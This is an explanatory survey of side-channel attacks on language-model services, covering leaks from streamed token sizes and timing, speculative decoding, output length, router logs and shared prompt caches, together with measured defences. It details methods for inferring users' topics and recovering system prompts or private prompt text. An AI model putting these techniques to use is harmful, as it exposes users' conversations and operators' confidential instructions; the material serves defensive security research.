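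In a test on 10,000 GPT-4 answers, Weiss and colleagues recovered the topic of the opening segment 54.5 per cent of the time and reconstructed 29 per cent of opening segments very closely. These figures apply only to openings, although Weiss and colleagues present them in their abstract as figures for responses. For whole responses, they recovered the topic 38 per cent of the time, and reconstructed 5.5 per cent very closely and 0.27 per cent exactly.

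The test for a recovered topic was also generous. A guess passed if its similarity to the original scored above 0.5, a threshold chosen by judgement. One sentence about foods that help mental focus and productivity was reconstructed as a sentence about weight loss and inflammation, and still passed.

Real traffic is messier, because servers sometimes put several tokens in one message. The success rates for openings on live services were:

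| Service | Little grouping of tokens | More grouping |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in a browser | 38% | 36% |
| OpenAI's marketplace of custom chatbots | 53% | 50% |
| OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs | 18% | 18% |
| Microsoft Copilot in a browser | 41% | 30% |

Of the 16 services examined, 11 had the weakness, including Anthropic's, and three more may have had it. Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot did not have it. The attack worked on English conversations and revealed nothing new about the models, since the major vendors already publish how their models split text into tokens.

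### Speculative decoding and uneven response times

In ordinary decoding, each token takes about the same time to produce, so the timing says little about the text. Many providers now use shortcuts that produce predictable text faster. The best known is speculative decoding, which pairs the large model with a small, fast "draft" model:

1. The draft model writes the next few tokens, say five, one after another.
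2. The large model checks all five in a single pass. This is quick because it can process the guesses in parallel, as it does a prompt during prefill.
3. The large model accepts the guesses up to the first one it disagrees with, and puts its own token there.
4. The draft model starts again from that point.

Suppose the draft model takes 2 milliseconds per token and the large model takes 30 milliseconds per pass. A round of five guesses and one pass of the large model to check them takes 40 milliseconds. If all five guesses are right, the average is 8 milliseconds per token, instead of 30 with the large model alone. If the first guess is wrong, the round produces only one token in 40 milliseconds. Text that the draft model can predict therefore arrives faster than the rest.

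In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) first checked whether OpenAI used any such shortcut. They sent GPT-4 easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers, and timed the first 100 tokens of each answer. The June 2023 release took equally long for both. Preview versions from the following winter were 10 per cent faster on easy requests than on hard ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast.

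In some answers from OpenAI's models, tokens began to arrive in a pattern of one long wait followed by two very fast tokens. This indicates that OpenAI had introduced a text-dependent shortcut in its serving system, but not which one, because speculative decoding and several similar methods could all produce the pattern. Any paying customer could have found this by timing the tokens.

The rest of their work concerns eavesdropping. They recorded the timing of many answers to two known prompts, "generate the first 50 numbers" and "generate 50 random numbers", then tried to tell from the timing alone which one a user had sent. They were right 94.7 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable OpenAI model they tried.

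Carlini and Nasr initially reached only 60 per cent accuracy on Claude 3 Opus, because Anthropic's servers sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which disrupted the timing. But each token came with about 150 bytes of formatting, so they could tell from a packet's size how many tokens it held. Correcting for this raised their accuracy to 100 per cent.

A real eavesdropper would face a much harder task than choosing between two known prompts. The researchers' more realistic tests used the ChatGPT website and combined timing with packet sizes. From a single answer, the attack distinguished medical questions from programming questions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, though the test used only 40 different questions. When a story could be in any of ten languages, the attack identified the right one about 49 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per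 cent for guessing.

Timing patterns can also go out of date. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5 worked for about a month and then suddenly did no better than chance, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. Accuracy declined gradually for GPT-4 but stayed high all month for the Claude models. An eavesdropper would therefore have to keep collecting fresh examples. A sudden drop in accuracy is also a sign to outsiders that the provider has changed something.

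A more intrusive version needs an attacker who can add text to the user's prompt but can't see the reply, such as a company whose app sends requests from the user's device. Suppose the prompt contains a secret number. The attacker appends an awkwardly worded question that the large model can answer but the draft model can't, such as whether the number starts with 7. The draft model always guesses "no". If the answer is "yes", the large model rejects the guess, and the second token arrives late.

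The timing revealed the answer only 56 per cent of the time when the question was plainly worded, because both models usually answered correctly. Carlini and Nasr had GPT-4o rephrase the question repeatedly and kept the versions that worked best, which raised the figure to 97 per cent. They tested this only on open models, with numbers between 1 and 1,000.

A later paper, *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, looked directly at the pattern of right and wrong guesses in speculative decoding. An observer can infer this pattern from packet sizes or from the number of tokens the server sends in each round, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's February 2026 post *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*. The experiments tried to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent, under four versions of speculative decoding. Accuracy ranged from 78 to 100 per cent when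 the models' answers varied little, and from 24 to 99.6 per cent with more randomness, compared with the 2 per cent expected from choosing at random.

The same abstract reports that an attacker could recover more than 25 tokens a second of confidential text from a store that the server used to make its predictions. That text belongs to the operator, so this is one of the few cases where traffic patterns exposed something other than a conversation. The attacks ran on research prototypes and vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models, not on a commercial provider's endpoint.

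### Output length as a clue

Turning off streaming would hide the gaps between tokens, but an observer could still measure the total response time. Because the model generates tokens at a roughly steady rate, the total time reveals approximately how many it wrote. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) used this to infer the language of a translation.

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, are usually more efficient in some languages than others. Suppose two translations are each 300 bytes long, and the server takes 0.3 seconds to start and then generates 100 tokens a second. If the first takes 0.9 seconds in total and the second takes 1.8, they have about 60 and 150 tokens, or 5 and 2 bytes per token, so they are probably in different languages. Zhang and colleagues combined bytes per token with a second measure, the length of the output divided by the length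 of the input, because the same sentence takes up more bytes in some languages.

Researchers profiled three translation models with 1,000 requests per language, for up to 13 languages, and then watched a simulated user who sent 1 to 50 requests in the same pair of languages. Using only response times and message lengths, they identified the language with an average precision of 76 to 83 per cent, depending on the model. Knowing the exact token counts gave almost the same results.

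Zhang and colleagues also studied classification, where an app asks a model to label a text and explain its choice. Models tend to write longer explanations for some labels than for others. The researchers inferred the label about 75 per cent of the time by timing GPT-4o's responses over the internet. In that test, the app's prompt included worked examples whose explanations also differed in length, which made the attack easier.

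Both attacks require the observer to know what task the app performs and to have practised on that task. An open-ended chat would be much harder to attack, because the length of an answer can depend on almost anything.

### Whisper Leak and the problem of rare topics

An employer or government monitoring a network is more likely to want to find the few people discussing a particular subject. In a paper published in November 2025, Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an observer could do this with 28 models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added random spaces to the prompts so that stored results from earlier requests would not distort the timing.

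They then trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the subject from packet sizes and timing, and tested them on unseen wordings. They scored the results by the area under the curve of precision against recall. Recall is the share of target conversations that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that are targets. A perfect classifier would score 100 per cent, and guessing would score about 50 per cent here because roughly half the conversations were targets.

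According to the paper's text, 17 models scored above 98 per cent, but its results table shows 13 that reached 98 per cent and 17 above 97. The highest-scoring models included some from OpenAI, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Google's Gemini models scored between 82 and 84 per cent, and one of Amazon's models scored lowest, at 71 per cent.

For most models, sizes revealed far more than timing. On Mistral Large, for example, the best score was 100 per cent using sizes alone and 64 per cent using timing alone. The recordings also showed how many tokens each provider grouped into a message, from one at OpenAI to about 55 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

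In real traffic, though, hardly anyone is asking about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated what would happen with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each target. If the classifier has recall $r$ and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of ordinary conversations, then

$$\mathrm{precision} = \frac{r}{r + 10{,}000\,f}$$

If there are 10,000 ordinary conversations for each target, a classifier that catches 90 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary conversations would raise 100 false alarms for every 0.9 true ones. More than 99 per cent of the people it flagged would be innocent. For at least half the alarms to be genuine, a classifier that catches one target in ten could wrongly flag no more than one ordinary conversation in 100,000.

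For 17 of the 28 models, the paper reports a precision of 100 per cent at recalls of 5 to 20 per cent. The classifier therefore raised no false alarms in the test at those recalls, but the test was far too small to show a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. The figures in the paper's table fit a test set of about 2,340 ordinary conversations, a fifth of the total. One false alarm among 2,340 is equivalent to 4.27 among 10,000. With one target conversation for every 10,000 ordinary ones and a recall of 50 per cent, precision would be 0.5 divided by 4.77, or 10.5 per cent, which is the figure the table gives for four of the models. At that recall, a test set of this size could not produce a precision between 10.5 and 100 per cent.

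Seeing no false alarms in 2,340 conversations is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a false-alarm rate as high as about one in 780. At that rate and a recall of 20 per cent, precision would be about 1.5 per cent, so the true precision could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 100 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or warn that these numbers are extrapolations and advise reading them conservatively.

A real attacker could do better than the test by collecting more training data or by waiting for several suspicious conversations from the same person. In an experiment on GPT-4o, the classifiers kept improving as the training data grew to more than 100,000 conversations. But real users have longer and more varied conversations over noisier connections, which could make the attack harder, and the test covered only one subject. The experiments show convincingly that the traffic carries information about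 the topic, but they do not show that anyone could already use it to pick out individuals from a large population.

### Padding, batching and dummy packets

Providers can add filler of random length to each message to disguise its size, send several tokens at once (batching), or mix in dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was easy to attack and hard to protect. Carlini and Nasr proposed sending one message at fixed intervals, leaving the message empty if no token is ready, and estimated the overhead from GPT-4o's timing.

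| Defence | Area under the curve, before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% → 92.9% | Some extra bandwidth |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% → 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Dummy packets | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
| One message every 10 ms | Not measured | 50–300% more bandwidth, almost no delay |
| One message every 80 ms | Not measured | Under 10% more bandwidth, 4–13 ms delay per token |

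Even these small drops in accuracy can produce many more false alarms when the topic is rare. McDonald and Bar Or, whose employer had introduced the padding defence, think it probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, but they add that better techniques could change that.

The defences worked better for some models than for others. Sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. But Alibaba's models already sent more than four tokens per message, and the classifiers still recognised their traffic almost perfectly. Adding dummy packets lowered the score of classifiers that used only packet sizes by 18 percentage points for one of xAI's models and did not lower it for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

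Sending messages at fixed intervals should remove the timing differences between tokens, but every message would also need to be the same size. Even then, an observer could tell how long the answer was from when the stream stopped, which is the clue Zhang and colleagues used. Hiding the length would require sending filler after the answer had finished.

Cloudflare added random padding in March 2024 in response to work by Weiss and colleagues. By October 2024, Carlini and Nasr believed that every affected service had fixed the token-length problem. Yet in 2025, classifiers that used only packet sizes still scored 97 to 99 per cent on OpenAI's models. Either the fixes did not cover the APIs, or they hid the lengths of individual tokens but not the overall pattern of packet sizes.

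After McDonald and Bar Or contacted providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding, which OpenAI applies by default, according to its chat reference. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already batching tokens, probably for efficiency rather than privacy. As of November 2025, some other providers had declined to make changes and several had not replied.

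### What a router's log reveals

None of these defences affects the records a gateway keeps. Many gateways include a router, a program that reads each request and sends it to a cheap or expensive model depending on how difficult the request seems or its topic. Companies can often tell the gateway not to store prompts and answers, but the log may still show which model handled each request. The preprint *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, October 2026) investigated whether that record reveals the request's topic.

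Here the observer is an insider, such as an administrator at the user's employer. Chen surveyed 11 gateways, routers and cloud platforms and found that at least six can record the model, the time and the caller without storing any content. OpenRouter and LiteLLM do so by default. An eavesdropper on the network might be able to compile a similar record by recognising each model from the timing of its traffic, but Chen didn't test this.

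Chen ran open-source routers on about 1.7 million real requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations. The main router, RouteLLM, scores each request by how much it would benefit from the stronger model, and Chen set the threshold so that half of ordinary requests went to that model. Because logs often include token counts, Chen compared sensitive requests only with ordinary requests of similar length, so that any remaining difference in routing would reveal information beyond length.

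RouteLLM sent requests involving harassment or self-harm to the strong model 19 percentage points less often than comparable requests. The first estimates were 32 and 24 points, but they shrank when Chen removed the many prompts that repeated ones already examined. Sexual requests went to the strong model 10 points more often. A second router sent all of these categories to the strong model less often, although its gap for self-harm nearly disappeared without the repeats. An observer would therefore need to know how each router behaves to infer anything from its choice of model.

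Medical requests showed the largest gap, 33 points, but these results are less reliable. A language model labelled the requests, and only 70 per cent of those it marked as medical matched reference labels from another AI model. Chen had set a minimum of 85 per cent in advance and so treats all the medical results as exploratory.

One routing decision reveals very little. RouteLLM sent 19 per cent of medical requests to the strong model, compared with 52 per cent of ordinary requests of similar length. Seeing a request go to the weak model therefore multiplies the odds that it is medical by 81/48, or about 1.7. Around 3 per cent of requests in the collection were medical, so the probability rises to only about 5 per cent.

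Routing decisions reveal more when an observer can see many of them for the same person. Chen tried to distinguish users who often asked medical questions from users who never did by counting how many of each user's first 20 requests went to the strong model. Given one user of each kind, this count ranked them correctly 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and the 75 per cent target Chen had set in advance. When the router sorted requests by subject and the log recorded its "health" label, the figure was 92 per cent, though Chen considers this an overestimate because the same labels had helped to select which requests to check.

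The first of these attacks needs only the number of requests sent to each model, which a bill can show. Access to the full log improved the ranking by just 2 percentage points.

The best defence Chen tested adjusts the threshold separately for each sensitive category, so that requests in that category reach the strong model as often as other requests of the same length. With accurate labels, this removed almost all of the gap for medical requests. In a separate benchmark, it changed answer accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But the gateway must recognise sensitive requests reliably, and with a lightweight classifier the defence removed only about half the gap.

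Another defence split each user's requests evenly between the two models by making every second routing decision the opposite of the one before. After any even number of requests, the count was the same for every user and revealed nothing. But the router still made the odd-numbered decisions as usual. Using only those entries in the log, Chen ranked users correctly 73 per cent of the time, almost as often as with no defence.

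## How shared prompt caches leak prompts and architecture, 2024–2026

A prompt cache shared between customers can leak information to any customer who sends a request and times the reply, whereas only someone inside the gateway or the user's company can read a router's log. The cache mostly leaks other people's text, including the hidden instructions that companies write for their chatbots. In one case, the timing also revealed what kind of model a provider was running.

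### Why a repeated opening gets a faster reply

The keys and values that a chat model stores for a token during prefill depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts open with the same 2,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are therefore the same in both. A server that has kept them from the first prompt can skip computing them for the second.

Reusing a stored prompt opening saves a lot of time. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, timed Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on an Nvidia A100 processor. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the server had to process a 2,119-token opening from scratch, and 32.8 milliseconds when the opening was already stored. With a 1,447-token opening, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds. Providers pass some of the saving on to customers. OpenAI turns caching on by default and discounts reused tokens by up to 95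 per cent.

A match has to start at the very first token. vLLM, for example, splits each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and labels them with a hash function $H$, which turns any input into a short string that is almost certainly unique to it. Each label depends on the block's own tokens and on the label of the block before:

$$h_0 = H(\text{block}_0), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1}, \text{block}_j)$$

Changing one token therefore changes the labels of its block and every later block. The server can reuse 124 blocks if two prompts first differ at token 1,990, but none if they first differ at token 5. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* therefore advises developers to put instructions and tool definitions first and the user's input last. Very short prompts, such as one of 900 tokens, never get a cache hit.

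The cached-token count that some providers include in their responses can leak the same information without any need to measure response times. If each customer has a separate cache, the count reveals only that customer's own earlier requests. If customers share a cache, a high count for a prompt that a customer has never sent means that someone else recently sent the same opening.

### From a fast reply to somebody's prompt

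*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a support chatbot whose prompts begin with a fixed instruction, followed by the customer's name and account number. An attacker who knows this template could send it with a guessed name. If the reply starts sooner than it does for an invented name, another user's prompt probably contained the guessed one. The attacker could then keep that name and guess the next piece of the prompt, extending the known text with each correct guess.

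The difficulty of recovering a cached prompt depends on how much of it the attacker already knows. With 16-token blocks, the attacker must guess all 16 tokens correctly to get a match. Addagada calculates that a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows about $10^{83}$ different blocks, so nobody could reconstruct free-form text this way. But if the attacker knows everything in the block except an eight-digit account number, there are only $10^8$ possibilities. Checking whether the cache holds one particular account number takes a single request.

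The system prompt is the information about the model most at risk. It comes first, is the same for every user of an application, and is often long, which makes the difference in timing larger. Addagada considers such shared openings the main source of cache hits between different users, and points out that they often contain a company's internal policies and tool definitions. A cache hit shows only that two texts match, so it doesn't reveal the model's weights or size.

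*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) describes a laboratory attack on a chatbot's system prompt. The researchers ran the chatbot on SGLang, a program for serving open models, and attacked it over a local network. They sent the chatbot an ordinary message, which put its system prompt in the cache, then tested guesses at it by sending prompts directly to the model. Addagada credits the attack with recovering every token when the server cached tokens one at a time, a setting that recent versions of vLLM no longer allow.

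Addagada describes two other early attacks. InputSnatch (2024) filled in blanks in templates and recovered 62 per cent of diseases and 13.5 per cent of symptom descriptions under realistic limits on time and request rate. It also worked on semantic caches, which return a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. PromptPeek (2025) succeeded 99 to 100 per cent of the time on SGLang. Addagada describes it as recognising which of a set of known prompts a victim had sent, whereas Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, describe it as testing possible continuations. These success rates are not comparable, because recognising a known prompt is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one.

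Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, doubted that the system-prompt attack threatened real services. The attackers needed more than 200 measurements per token on average, even though they faced no internet delays, knew what kind of prompts to expect, and could clear the cache whenever they wanted.

### An audit of 17 providers

To find out which commercial services shared their caches, Gu and colleagues played both victim and attacker on 17 providers' APIs in September and early October 2024. Each measurement worked as follows:

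1. The victim's account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each of which counted as one token. It sent the prompt 1, 5 or 25 times, in case the provider spread requests over several servers with separate caches.
2. The attacker's account sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and the researchers timed the first token.
3. For comparison, they also timed a completely new random prompt, which could not be in the cache.

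Gu and colleagues collected 250 timings of possible cache hits and 250 of misses, and compared them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures the largest difference between the shares of replies in the two groups that arrived within any given time. For example, if 80 per cent of the possible hits and 10 per cent of the misses arrived within 200 milliseconds, the difference at that point would be 0.7. The p-value is the probability of a largest difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no caching. They required a p-value below one in 100 million. The most expensive test of a chat model cost $8.44.

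They began with a single account, then moved to two accounts in the same organisation and finally to unrelated accounts. They detected caching at eight providers, and seven of these shared a cache between unrelated customers:

| Provider and model | Widest sharing detected | Victim requests needed | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 25 | 80% |
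| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 5 | 84% |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 1 | 77% |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 5 | 71% |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 25 | 78% |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 1 | 90% |
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | All customers | 1 | 100% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | One organisation | 1 | 84% |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | One organisation | 1 | 79% |

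Average precision is the area under the precision–recall curve, as in the Whisper Leak tests, and guessing would again score about 50 per cent. The Replicate figure uses times reported by the server, which exclude network delay, while the others use times measured by the customer. All the figures come from long prompts. In further tests on three of the services, the score fell towards 50 per cent as the prompts, or the parts they shared, became shorter.

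Gu and colleagues' results for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini match Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation, which suggests that the method works. But a negative result doesn't prove that there was no cache. They found no timing difference for DeepSeek, even though its responses reported cached tokens. Results also varied by provider. They detected caching for Claude 3 Haiku at Anthropic but not at Amazon, and for GPT-4o mini at OpenAI but not at Azure.

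Gu and colleagues notified the affected providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, and OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache between organisations.

### How a partial match revealed a model's design

The audit also revealed unpublished information about the architecture of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. This is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that programs can find other texts with similar meanings. Some embedding models are decoder-only transformers, like nearly all chat models, in which each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. Others are encoders, in which each token can use information from the whole text.

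The prompts "a b c d" and "a b c x" differ only in their fourth token. In a decoder-only model, the keys and values for "a", "b" and "c" don't depend on that token, so the server can reuse them. In an encoder, the first layer mixes information from the fourth token into the other three, so their keys and values differ between the two prompts from the second layer onwards, and the server can't reuse the stored results. Prompts with the same beginning but different endings can therefore benefit from this kind of caching only if the model is decoder-only.

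Gu and colleagues found that text-embedding-3-small replied faster when a prompt shared the first 95 per cent of its text with an earlier one. Changing the ending changed the embedding, so OpenAI was not returning a stored result for a similar text. They concluded that the model was a decoder-only transformer, assuming it was a transformer. The assumption matters because a recurrent network, an older design that reads text from left to right, could also reuse its work on a shared beginning.

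The reasoning is sound, but Gu and colleagues report no confirmation from OpenAI, whereas OpenAI had confirmed the model widths that Carlini and colleagues extracted. The method requires only an ordinary account and the customer's own prompts, so giving each customer a separate cache doesn't prevent it. To stop it, the provider would have to turn caching off or delay the fast replies.

The embeddings also showed when the cache was in use. When Gu and colleagues sent the same text 25 times, most replies took around 90 milliseconds and contained identical values. A few took about 35 milliseconds, and their values differed from the others by between 0.00001 and 0.0001. Gu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI stored the cached results at lower precision. Some of the slower replies also contained different values, possibly because a different type of processor had handled them.

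### How many measurements an attacker needs

The number of measurements needed to tell hits from misses depends on two quantities. One is the average gap between their response times, $\Delta$. The other is the noise, $\sigma$, which is the standard deviation of response times caused by everything else, such as network delays. Averaging $n$ replies reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. If the noise follows a bell curve, keeping the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a hit both at 5 per cent takes about

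$$n \approx 2\,(1.645 + 1.645)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 21.6 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

replies of each kind. The number 1.645 is how many standard deviations from the average cut off the top 5 per cent of a bell curve. Because the ratio is squared, halving the gap quadruples the number of replies needed.

Suppose the noise is 50 milliseconds. In Addagada's test, caching a 2,119-token opening saved 116.8 milliseconds, which an attacker could detect with four replies of each kind. But an attacker who already knows most of a prompt needs to detect one more block of 16 tokens. Addagada's times for uncached prompts imply that each extra token took about 0.068 milliseconds to process, so the gap for a block is only 1.08 milliseconds, and detecting it would take about 46,000 replies of each kind. Real response times also have occasional long delays, which make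 averages less reliable than the formula assumes.

Collecting that many replies is hard because testing a guess puts it in the cache, so a second attempt is fast whether or not anyone else has sent the same text. Before trying again, the attacker has to wait for the entry to expire or push it out with unrelated requests, which may also remove the victim's entry. System prompts are easier to test repeatedly because an attacker can put the prompt back in the cache by sending the chatbot another message.

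Gu and colleagues avoided this problem in their audit by using a new random prompt for every measurement and sending the victim's requests themselves. Their extremely low p-values therefore show that customers shared a cache, but not that an attacker could have read anyone's prompt. They tried to find a practical way to extract prompts but failed because they couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token. They think prompts that add a few private details to a known template may be easier to extract.

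### Sharing a cache through OpenRouter

Even if a provider gives each organisation a separate cache, a gateway can undo the separation. OpenRouter, for example, normally uses its own credentials, so all of its users appear to the provider as one organisation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested whether those users also shared a cache.

Between 12 November and 8 December 2025, Fahey sent requests to one model each at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. The method was similar to that of Gu and colleagues, with 250 pairs of measurements in each condition and prompts of 4,096 tokens, of which the first 3,891 matched. Fahey also checked the cached-token counts. The results for requests from two different accounts were:

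| Provider | Called directly | Through OpenRouter's credentials | Through OpenRouter with users' own provider keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Cached tokens in 100% of responses with a count | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Replies 42 ms faster on average (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Cached tokens in 4.8% of responses | No sharing detected |

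In the tests shown in the last column, requests still went through OpenRouter, but each user supplied a separate provider key, and the cache sharing disappeared. The shared credentials therefore caused the problem, not the routing itself. The result for direct requests to Fireworks also suggests that the company had fixed the sharing that Gu and colleagues found in 2024.

The evidence for OpenAI is less clear. Fahey had decided to count a cache as shared only if more than half of the responses reported enough cached tokens, and 12 of 250 (4.8 per cent) did. But the prompts were random, so even a few long matches between accounts are very unlikely to be coincidences. The 12 responses are good evidence that some sharing occurred, although an attacker would usually have missed it.

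The paper's text gives p-values between 0.13 and 0.69 for direct requests from different accounts, but its table gives 0.0083 for Groq. In that test, prompts that matched the other account's took 292 milliseconds on average, compared with 432 for new ones. The p-value is still far above Fahey's threshold of one in 100 million, and Groq reported no cached tokens. Fahey ran six tests in which no sharing should have occurred, and there is about a 5 per cent chance that at least one would give a p-value that low by accident. Timing on Groq was also erratic, with cached replies slower than uncached ones when a single account repeated its own text directly.

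Fahey showed that one OpenRouter user could detect whether another had recently sent a particular long text. The study covered only three providers and three models, and it did not recover anyone's prompt. Gu and colleagues had reported that they couldn't reconstruct prompts token by token, although Fahey writes that they had shown it to be feasible.

Fahey contacted OpenRouter on 14 November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper in December. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey invited it to the repository. A gateway can fix the problem only if the provider lets it mark which user each request belongs to. OpenAI has a setting that influences which server handles a request. Giving each user a different value would make shared hits less likely, but not impossible.

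Requests made with a company's stolen key would count as coming from inside that company's organisation, so a thief could use the provider's cache to test guesses about what the company's own applications had sent. A customer with a separate account could not do this. None of these researchers tested a stolen key, and the thief would still need good guesses. Splitting the cache within an organisation would limit the damage. According to Pennas and colleagues, Anthropic now gives each workspace its own cache, while OpenAI's caches still cover the whole organisation.

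### When a busy server hides the gap

Pennas and colleagues measured how much the response times of cache hits and misses overlapped on their own servers. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and varied the length of the shared text, the type of processor and the number of requests per second.

The difference in response time between cache hits and misses was easier to see with longer shared texts and larger models, because each hit saved more work. The smallest model showed almost no difference. Faster processors narrowed the gap because they also handled misses more quickly. Heavy traffic obscured it most, because requests spent more time waiting for other requests than the cache saved. When many requests arrived each second, hits became nearly indistinguishable from misses for every model tested.

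Yan and Zhang also found that larger models leaked more. They repeated the system-prompt researchers' method on three undefended models, trying to find one hidden token among 467 candidates. The method found the token 6 per cent of the time on a model with 1.8 billion parameters, 33 per cent on one with 8 billion and 92 per cent on one with 14 billion. These tests favoured the attacker, because the server handled only one request at a time. Gu and colleagues, however, found no clear relationship on Fireworks' live service between a model's size and how easily they could detect a cache hit. Providers may run larger models on more or faster processors, which would narrow the difference.

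Heavy traffic is not a reliable defence, because an attacker can wait for a quiet period, and server load does not obscure a cached-token count.

### Separating users, flagging text and delaying replies

The simplest defence is to stop users from sharing a cache, but the server must then process common prompt openings again for every user. Three designs from 2026 try to keep some of the benefit of sharing. One is Addagada's KVGov, and the other two have the same names as the papers that introduced them.

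| Defence | What it guarantees | Cost in speed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches, or a different salt for each user | No hits on other users' text | First token 44–46% later in one test | Inferences about architecture, and users who share credentials |
| KVGov with a salt only on private text | No hits on other users' private text | Estimated loss of 7% of caching's time saving | Shared openings, including system prompts |
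| CacheSolidarity | Other users can't extend a match beyond flagged text | Within 5–10% of full sharing | Correct first guesses, and secrets in the first block |
| Mirage | Similar timing for hits and misses after repeated guessing | Under 1.5% on public text, and much slower replies during an attack | The first guess, and cached-token counts |

A salt is an extra value that the server adds before computing a block's label. KVGov derives each user's salt from the user's identity and a secret key, then adds it to the first block. Each label depends on the one before it, so the salt changes every label in the prompt, and identical prompts from two users no longer match. Computing the salt takes about a millionth of a second. vLLM already has an optional setting that works the same way.

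Developers can get a similar effect without changing the server. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* suggests placing a unique session identifier early in the prompt, which prevents the text after it from matching anyone else's. OpenAI advises developers who want to save money to do the opposite and keep the beginning of the prompt the same.

The real cost of separating users is lost reuse. On a 14-billion-parameter model, Yan and Zhang found that separate caches and salts increased the median time to first token by 44 to 46 per cent. Addagada therefore proposes adding the salt only where the private part of the prompt begins. With 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, the estimated time to first token is 41.2 milliseconds, compared with 32.8 for a full hit and 149.6 for a miss. The share of the time saving that remains is

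$$\frac{149.6 - 41.2}{149.6 - 32.8} \approx 93\%$$

Addagada calculated this figure from measurements of ordinary caching and did not test the modified version. The attack results come from a simulation, in which a salt reduced the success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Addagada acknowledges that both numbers follow from how the simulation works. The idea also requires someone to decide where the private text starts, and vLLM's setting can add a salt only at the beginning of the prompt.

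A more serious problem arises if the system prompt itself is secret. Addagada argues that salting the shared opening adds no security, because every user's prompt contains it and an attacker can't tell from a hit which user sent it. Leaving the opening unsalted therefore doesn't expose users, but it keeps the system prompt in a shared cache, where an attacker who can send prompts directly to the model could still test guesses about it. Elsewhere in the paper, Addagada calls recovering such openings prompt theft.

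CacheSolidarity tracks how users reuse each other's cached text to determine what to separate. It records who first created each block. Suppose Alice's prompt contains a template followed by her name, and Bob sends the same template with a different name. Bob can reuse the template, but the system flags the last block the two prompts have in common. If Carol then sends the template with Alice's name, the match stops at the flagged block, so she can't tell that her guess was right. Alice can still reuse her whole cached prompt.

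An attacker could still succeed by guessing correctly on the first try, before anyone else had triggered the flag. CacheSolidarity also can't protect a secret in the first block, because there is no earlier block to flag. In simulated attacks on real collections of prompts, it protected 96 per cent of the prompts that contained private information. Its replies started up to 30 per cent sooner than with separate caches. It can stop enforcing the flags when heavy traffic hides the timing gap. Administrators choose how much overlap counts as safe, and a bad choice would leave users exposed.

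Mirage keeps the shared cache but hides the time it saves. For each user, it counts how many different continuations they have tried after the same sensitive opening. The first continuation passes through at normal speed. If a second follows quickly, the count exceeds a limit, and Mirage delays that reply and later ones so that cache hits take about as long as slow misses. It delays every token by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change. The count falls over time. After two continuations in quick succession, it takes about 138 seconds to fall back to the limit, but a new continuation at that point would exceed the limit again and be delayed.

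In Yan and Zhang's tests, a first request took 150 milliseconds to return its first token, and a request during an attack took 418 milliseconds. The success rates of three known attacks fell to 0.4 per cent or less. Because the server can work on other requests during the delay, the server handled about 1.6 times as much traffic on one model as it could with separate caches.

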